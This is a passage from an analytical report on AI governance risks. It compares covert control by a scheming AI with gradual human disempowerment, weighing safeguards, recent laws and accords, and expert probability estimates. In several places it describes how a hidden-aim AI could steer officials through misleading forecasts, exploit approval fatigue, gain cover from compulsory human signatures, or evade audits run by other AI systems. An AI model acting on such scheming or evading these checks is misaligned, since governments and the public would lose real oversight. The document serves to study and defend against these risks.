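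Officials may also relax the limits one at a time. To guard against this, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose fixing thresholds in advance, so that a long series of small AI purchases would eventually trigger safeguards. A court could let AI draft internal research memos, but if AI began to recommend bail or sentences, the court would automatically have to tell the people affected, keep a full record of the reasoning, require human approval and offer an appeal. The threshold is hard to set, since a research memo that describes a defendant unfairly can determine her bail as effectively as an explicit recommendation.

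Keeping human experts gives people a realistic alternative to the AI's draft, and it need not cost much. A ministry that wants 50 budget economists, each working for 25 years, has to train only two a year. The economists would need to write part of a real budget regularly to keep their skills. They would also need revenue figures that had not passed through the AI, or they would be working from false data.

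Individuals may not keep up this expertise unless someone pays them to. MIT's website on the future of work describes a model in which people add to shared knowledge whenever they make the effort to learn something themselves. AI advice saves them that effort, so it benefits each person but reduces what is shared. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. The model also has a critical level of shared knowledge below which the dynamics change. It is only a model, but it suggests that retaining expertise would matter most with the best AI systems, even though they would make it look least useful.

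Organisations can sometimes recover a skill they have dropped. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. It could do so because people who knew the method were still available to teach it. A finance ministry that waited 40 years to take work back from AI would not have such people.

| Safeguard | Effect on covert AI control | Effect on gradual disempowerment | How it can fail |
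|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Removes the hidden aim | Little, and it may speed up delegation | Good behaviour does not prove success |
| Inspection and outside audits | Expose the aim | Almost none | Auditors see too little or depend on AI |
| Secure development | Prevents tampering with new models | Almost none | An aim can emerge from ordinary training |
| Independent suppliers | Limit how many offices one AI can steer | Make it easier to change supplier, but not to do without AI | The AIs share blind spots or cooperate |
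| Taxes on AI and support for human work | Little | Weaken the pressure to replace people | Companies move abroad |
| Minimum human participation | Little if the AI picks the options | Keeps some decisions in human hands | People approve whatever they receive |
| Tracking who decides | Does not reveal who is steering | Gives early warning | Voting rules hide agenda control |
| Slower development | Gives researchers time to detect hidden aims | Gives institutions time to adapt | Rivals continue, and existing AI spreads |
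| Limits on delegation | Reduce what an AI can reach | Keep some work in human hands | Officials relax them, or advice alone is enough |
| Retained expertise | Provides an independent check | Lets people take decisions back | The ministry cuts the cost or loses its own data |

### Safeguards that work against each other

A legal requirement that a person sign every decision would protect nominal authority. An official who has to sign 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is rarely enough to disagree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identified "approval fatigue" as a weakness, in which people get used to the requests and stop reading them. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced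 users approve an AI agent's actions automatically more often but also interrupt it more often, so fewer manual approvals do not always mean less oversight.

Compulsory human signatures would probably help a hidden AI controller, because they would make its decisions lawful, reassure the public and provide a human to blame when something went wrong. The requirement would work better if it covered fewer decisions and included checks that people were really making them. Officials could write down their own view before seeing the AI's, as Boudreaux says he does because he worries he will tend to accept whatever the AI gives him. A separate office could also add obviously bad drafts to the ones awaiting signature and count how many get signed.

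A single trusted AI overseer would create a more dangerous conflict. It could enforce limits on every company and country at once, which would end the race that pushes them to delegate, much as Bostrom hoped a good singleton might. But if it had a hidden aim, it would have complete covert control from the first day. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a single central AI project would be a single point of failure. Outsiders would know far less than the project about how to detect secret loyalties, and the project's own audits would be unreliable because the AI carrying them out might also be disloyal. Even a loyal overseer would leave humanity with no practical way to govern without it. A narrower system, such as one that only counted the chips in data centres and whose results human inspectors could check, would be much less risky but would do much less to end the race.

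Using many suppliers has the opposite drawback. Suppose each supplier's AI has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden aim, independently of the others. If all ministries use one supplier, there is a 10 per cent chance that one AI steers the whole government. If five suppliers each serve a fifth of the ministries, the chance that hidden aims affect most ministries falls below 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one ministry has a scheming AI rises to

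1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 per cent

Many people would accept that exchange, since the rest of the government could repair one captured ministry. But the five suppliers also compete for contracts, and each can win business by offering to automate a little more than the others. The government would have to set the same limits on delegation for all five, so that they competed on the quality of their work rather than on how many people the government could dismiss.

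Better alignment can also speed up gradual disempowerment. Officials have good reason to hand more work to an AI that does what they ask, and the people who used to do that work lose their influence whether the AI is honest or not. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that even a well-aligned model makes it easy to flood a public consultation with sensible, polite submissions. The agency may then need AI to read them. They also point out that when a government buys an AI, it gets the developer's choices about what the AI should refuse or treat as legitimate. When alignment works as intended, some of the government's judgement therefore passes to the developer.

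This is a reason to ask whom an AI should serve when an organisation's wishes and its members' interests differ, but not a reason to leave AI misaligned, which would bring back the danger of covert control. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on aligning whole systems of people, institutions and AI, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

Even using AI to search for a scheming AI can deepen people's dependence on AI. Casper and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and that human operators may struggle to verify the results. A ministry that bought a second AI to watch the first would be better protected against covert control, but it would also have one more system that its staff could not replace. Developers could reduce this problem by having people continue to do a sample of the checks themselves.

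### What recent laws and commitments cover

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals mainly with dangers that resemble covert control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet some of their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, reduce any they judge unacceptable, and track serious incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks they must always assess, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, which are both relevant to an AI that steers a minister through its advice.

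The code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can avoid this if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption could let a model with hidden aims skip outside evaluation, since two models with similar test scores might have different aims.

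The chapter applies to models, not to the AI systems that organisations build from them, and the people who led its drafting expected it to cover only about five to 15 companies. Developers must consider how others may use a model, but a ministry that buys one has no duties under the chapter. Article 14 of the AI Act itself, which Casper and colleagues describe, is more relevant to the gradual scenario. It requires that people be able to disregard or override the output of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. This lets officials reject an output, but it doesn't ensure that they have anything to use instead.

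Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that AI developers should identify, respond to and report. This could reveal an AI's early, clumsy attempts to gain power, but gradual disempowerment may never produce an incident to report.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is narrower still. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

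1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outsider checks them too.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The second, third and fourth layers could help against covert control, but only if the first is designed to detect it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's text, in which the companies promise to monitor areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to prevent models from hacking. A budget system that steers a ministry through misleading forecasts involves none of these threats, although a thorough alignment check might catch it. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard,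 has no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. Its signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

The accord does not cover how much work governments or employers should hand to AI. This is understandable in an agreement with companies that sell AI, since they would be promising to limit their own sales. Most limits on delegation would have to come from the organisations that buy AI, or from laws that bind those organisations.

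Both scenarios can fall outside even a careful set of rules, such as the ten principles for managing AI agents in the Singapore Consensus's companion report. The principles include giving agents few permissions, recording their actions and making sure people can interrupt them. Casper and colleagues state that these controls address agents that malfunction or that somebody has misused or compromised. The companion report does not address agents that work exactly as designed and effectively pursue misaligned goals. Casper and colleagues add that even full compliance would not rule out harm that spreads through society to people who had nothing to do with an agent.

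### Choosing without knowing which scenario is under way

Suppose one of the two scenarios has begun, each would do equal harm, and the finance ministry can afford only one programme. A search for hidden aims would prevent 60 per cent of the harm under covert control and none under gradual disempowerment. Rules on human participation would prevent 40 per cent under gradual disempowerment and none under covert control. Keeping economists and independent data would prevent 30 per cent either way. If p is the probability of covert control, the expected reductions in harm are

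- 60p per cent for the search
- 40(1 − p) per cent for participation rules
- 30 per cent for retained expertise

With these invented figures, retained expertise is the best choice when p is between 25 and 50 per cent. The search is better above that range, and participation rules are better below it. So a safeguard that works in both cases is not always the best one, especially for someone fairly sure which danger is greater.

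The comparison leaves out an important advantage of retaining expertise, which is that the ministry needs economists to run the trial with 20 offices that might show which scenario it faces. It therefore makes sense to protect expertise first, even if covert control seems unlikely, because the ministry can add an audit or a participation rule next year but cannot quickly train a generation of economists.

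A second priority is to avoid steps that would be disastrous if the guess about the scenario were wrong. A single AI overseer might work very well against a destructive race, but it would be very hard to remove if it turned out to have an aim of its own. A rule that only requires more signatures is less dangerous, but it could lead parliament to believe that the problem was under control. Contracts that let the ministry leave a supplier at short notice and records that the AI cannot edit are useful in either scenario, and both are easy to abandon if they turn out not to be needed.

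If a trial showed that money moved towards one aim wherever a particular AI was in use, the ministry should remove that AI, preserve the records and warn other institutions that use the same model. It should not assume that removing the AI had restored the minister's authority. If the trial found no such pattern but the offices still could not manage without AI, replacing the supplier would achieve very little. The ministry would do better to spend the money on people, on time for them to decide, and on an agreement with other governments to keep both.

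## How probable each scenario is judged to be

The best safeguard for the finance ministry depended on how likely covert AI control was compared with gradual disempowerment. Researchers have published many estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but most combine these two scenarios with others, such as war.

### Dividing up a catastrophe

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett published a survey of AI safety and governance researchers in 2021. They contacted 135 researchers, and 75 answered. Respondents assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause.

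On average, respondents gave 16 per cent to one hostile superintelligence, 16 per cent to influence-seeking systems and 18 per cent to systems that optimise the wrong measures. War and misuse got 26 per cent between them, and other scenarios got 25. (Rounding brings the total to 101.)

The scenarios about influence-seeking AIs and optimising the wrong measures come from the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Optimising the wrong measures is the closest match for gradual disempowerment, since nobody plans the result. None of the scenarios matches covert AI control well. The superintelligence doesn't need human institutions, and the influence-seeking AIs have no common plan and probably end by causing a visible breakdown.

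To get the chance that one of these scenarios actually happens, one has to multiply its share by the chance of any AI catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the respondents' median for that as about 10 per cent, so the chance of a catastrophe from optimising the wrong measures would be

0.10 × 0.18 = 1.8 per cent

This figure is very rough because it combines a median with an average, and individual estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

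The nearly equal shares also hide strong disagreement among respondents. Each scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, while 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett defined the catastrophe broadly enough to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. They later agreed they should have made this clearer to respondents.

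Experts were still divided a few years later. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree and two rejected it. The other eight took no clear side, but they did not necessarily doubt it, since McLean did not discuss every subject with everyone. Some experts were more worried about instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions.

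### What recent estimates refer to

More recent figures come from larger surveys and from people who work on AI, but few refer to the same event. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risks surveyed prospective attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasts from a panel of experts.

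The Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, published his estimate after a colleague resigned over the danger. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave his in an interview with Rob Wiblin. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes an older estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

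| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | Within a decade | Over 10% |
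| Duvenaud, August 2025 | The loss of almost everything he values | By 2100 | 70–80% |
| Amodei, date not given | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given | 10–25% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | By the end of 2050 | Median 62% |

The expert panel's figure is high partly because it would count a single accident that killed 50 people and left every government in charge. Amodei's figure includes misuse, because it combines the risk of a fault in the AI with the risk of something going wrong with people, organisations or states. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction, so it excludes any future in which people survive without power.

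Duvenaud's estimate depends heavily on his values, so it could fall without any change in what he expects to happen. He told Wiblin that it would drop to between 5 and 10 per cent if he thought it was good for competition to replace humanity with other flourishing beings.

The summit's attendees also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not consider people disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Two attendees who answered 25 per cent could therefore have had quite different futures in mind.

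In the discussion of that survey, a researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt, who guesses that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction within 300 years. Together these figures give

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9 per cent

so he could give his estimate of the danger as 35 or as 9 per cent, depending on which event someone asked him about.

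The AI Impacts median deserves some caution too. It doubled from 5 per cent in 2023, but across three versions of the question only 51 per cent of researchers gave an answer of 10 per cent or more, so the median would have been lower if two in every hundred had chosen a smaller number. The wording also affects the median, which in 2023 was either 5 or 10 per cent depending on the version, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About a tenth of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

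In late 2025, 272 experts judged how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists five that stayed above 10 per cent even if governments and organisations took cost-effective precautions. They include dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power. However, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a catastrophe could mean losses of more than $100 billion, a million deaths, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An AI could cause losses that large without any institution losing its authority. Centralised power could also belong to a few humans, and an AI with dangerous capabilities need not have a hidden aim.

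Some experts don't give a number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, which could happen in either scenario. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers both passive and active loss of control, and reports that experts do not agree on how likely it is.

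### What AI safety leaders would fund

The February 2026 survey also asked which dangers should get more resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Humans using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest, with an average of 0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AI capable of doing most jobs by 2032 tended to want more resources for work on misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected such AI later tended to want fewer.

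The organisers had asked how to change current spending, so these answers don't show that the respondents thought a takeover by misaligned AI was unlikely. A respondent could think misaligned AI was the greater danger but that enough people were already working on it. Duvenaud makes a similar distinction. He thinks research on the usual kind of AI takeover still gets far too little money, and that research on keeping civilisation aligned with people is even more underfunded, although progress on it is much harder.

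A critic objected that the organisers had invited many people who already shared a set of views and had given them memos arguing for more work on human takeovers. One of the survey's authors replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. In any case, all 59 respondents were leaders or prominent thinkers in a field that people join because they worry about these risks, so their estimates are likely to be higher than those of AI experts in general.

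### The overlap between 40 and 10 per cent

One participant in the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper estimated the probability of roughly these two scenarios. The participant put gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration with a loss of democracy, at about 40 per cent and, after allowing for safeguards, direct takeover by a scheming AI at about 10 per cent.

The 40 per cent estimate includes futures in which a few people hold all the power, and the 10 per cent estimate is for a direct takeover, which might not leave any institutions in place. The 30-point difference therefore doesn't show how much more likely gradual disempowerment is than covert AI control.

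Power concentration could account for most of the 40 per cent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains a guess that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If the 40 per cent were split ten to one between power concentration and all humans losing power, the latter would account for only about 3.6 per cent (40/11). The participant might well reject that ratio, but the 40 per cent figure is consistent with it.

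The estimates also depend on different conditions. The participant allowed for safeguards in the 10 per cent but mentioned none for the 40, and gave no date for either. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as what happens "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". Suppose someone gives it a 40 per cent chance on that condition, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that something more dramatic does happen first. The overall chance of gradual disempowerment is then

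0.70 × 0.40 = 28 per cent

Even with the same conditions and period, the two events can overlap. The chance that at least one of them happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The next table applies this to the participant's figures, where A is gradual disempowerment or power concentration and B is a takeover by a scheming AI.

| Relation between A and B | Both happen | At least one happens | A happens without B |
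|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| They are independent | 4% | 46% | 36% |
| Half of the takeovers happen within A | 5% | 45% | 35% |
| All of the takeovers happen within A | 10% | 40% | 30% |

The first row is hard to believe, because people who have handed their institutions to AI would find it harder to stop a takeover. Duvenaud gave no figures when Wiblin asked him to divide his estimate between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he had said earlier that the most likely future was some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a faster takeover. Someone with that view would count the same future under both headings.

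Subtracting the chance of B from the chance of A gives the chance of A without B only in the last row, where every takeover happens within A. Still, the total changes by at most 10 percentage points from the first row to the last. Whether the 40 per cent includes rule by a few humans could matter far more.

### Covert control with institutions left standing

None of these estimates is for covert AI control itself, but the participant also gave scheming by AI a 20 per cent chance. An AI can't rule covertly without hiding its aims, so on this view covert control is at most 20 per cent likely.

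It should be much less likely than that, because a scheming AI would also have to prefer hidden control, reach enough institutions and stay undetected. Suppose the chances of these are 30, 30 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of covert control is then

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.9 per cent

If the chances were 60, 60 and 80 per cent, the result would be 5.8 per cent, more than six times as high. No one has measured any of these numbers, so the range could easily be wider.

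Multiplying probabilities like this can give too low a result if the steps are treated as independent. For example, an AI capable enough to influence 50 institutions would probably also be better than most at hiding its influence. An estimate also needs to specify how long covert control must last. An AI that steered a government for six months before seizing power openly would count under a loose definition but not under one that required ten years.

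### Assumptions that change the estimates

Five assumptions explain much of the disagreement, and several of them affect the two scenarios differently.

| Change in assumption | Effect on covert AI control | Effect on gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is faster | Mixed: less time to find hidden aims, but the AI also needs institutions for less time | Mixed: less time to adapt, but a takeover may come first |
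| Alignment is more successful | Much less likely | Disputed: fewer misaligned systems, but more delegation |
| Competition is stronger | Mixed: companies test less, but rivals may expose a scheme | More likely, because keeping humans in charge costs more |
| There are more leading AI systems | Less likely, unless the systems cooperate | More likely, because more owners have to agree to stop |
| Concealment is easier | More likely | Little direct effect |

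Jedlička points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving before it could replace most workers, governments would still need their citizens, and any probability estimate that assumed continued progress would be too high. Very rapid progress could also make gradual disempowerment less likely. If AI research sped up greatly but ideas spread between companies no faster than today, a one-year lead could be worth as much as a lead of several decades is now. One system might then take over openly before gradual disempowerment had time to occur.

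In the February 2026 survey, people who expected advanced AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in expected dates therefore account for about 6 per cent of the variation in those estimates (the square of the correlation).

Improving the chance of successful alignment can reduce the probability of covert control by a much larger proportion than that of gradual disempowerment. Suppose covert control has a 10 per cent chance if alignment fails and none if it succeeds, while gradual disempowerment has a 30 per cent chance if alignment fails and 20 per cent if it succeeds. Raising the chance of successful alignment from 50 to 80 per cent would reduce the probability of covert control from 5 to 2 per cent, and that of gradual disempowerment from 25 to 22 per cent.

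Critics such as Greenblatt doubt that humanity could lose power if every AI served its user, so they would put the chance of that far below 20 per cent. If it were 2 per cent, the same improvement in alignment would more than halve the chance of gradual disempowerment, from 16 to 7.6 per cent. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* supports a higher estimate, because it describes ways people could permanently lose power even if AI systems always shut down when asked and generally didn't seek power for themselves.

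AI systems may also be somewhat misaligned without scheming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats this as the most distinctive case for the gradual scenario but doubts that it would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years while people lost influence. If the systems were aligned enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next, but badly misaligned systems might sabotage the work.

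A larger number of leading AI systems tends to raise the estimate for gradual disempowerment and lower the one for covert AI control. If only a few companies and two governments controlled the best AI, their leaders could more easily agree not to compete away their own power, but a single hidden aim could also spread through a large part of the world's institutions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes its best case for everyone losing power when it considers a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms adapting the models. Covert control would be much harder in that world. Someone who changed their mind about which of these worlds to expect might still give the same answer to the February 2026 survey, because one danger could fall by as much as the other rose.

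The better an AI can hide, the less people should lower their estimate of the probability of covert control after years without an exposed scheme. Gradual disempowerment is easier to observe, so estimates of its probability should depend more on evidence such as whether finance offices cope when humans take decisions back.
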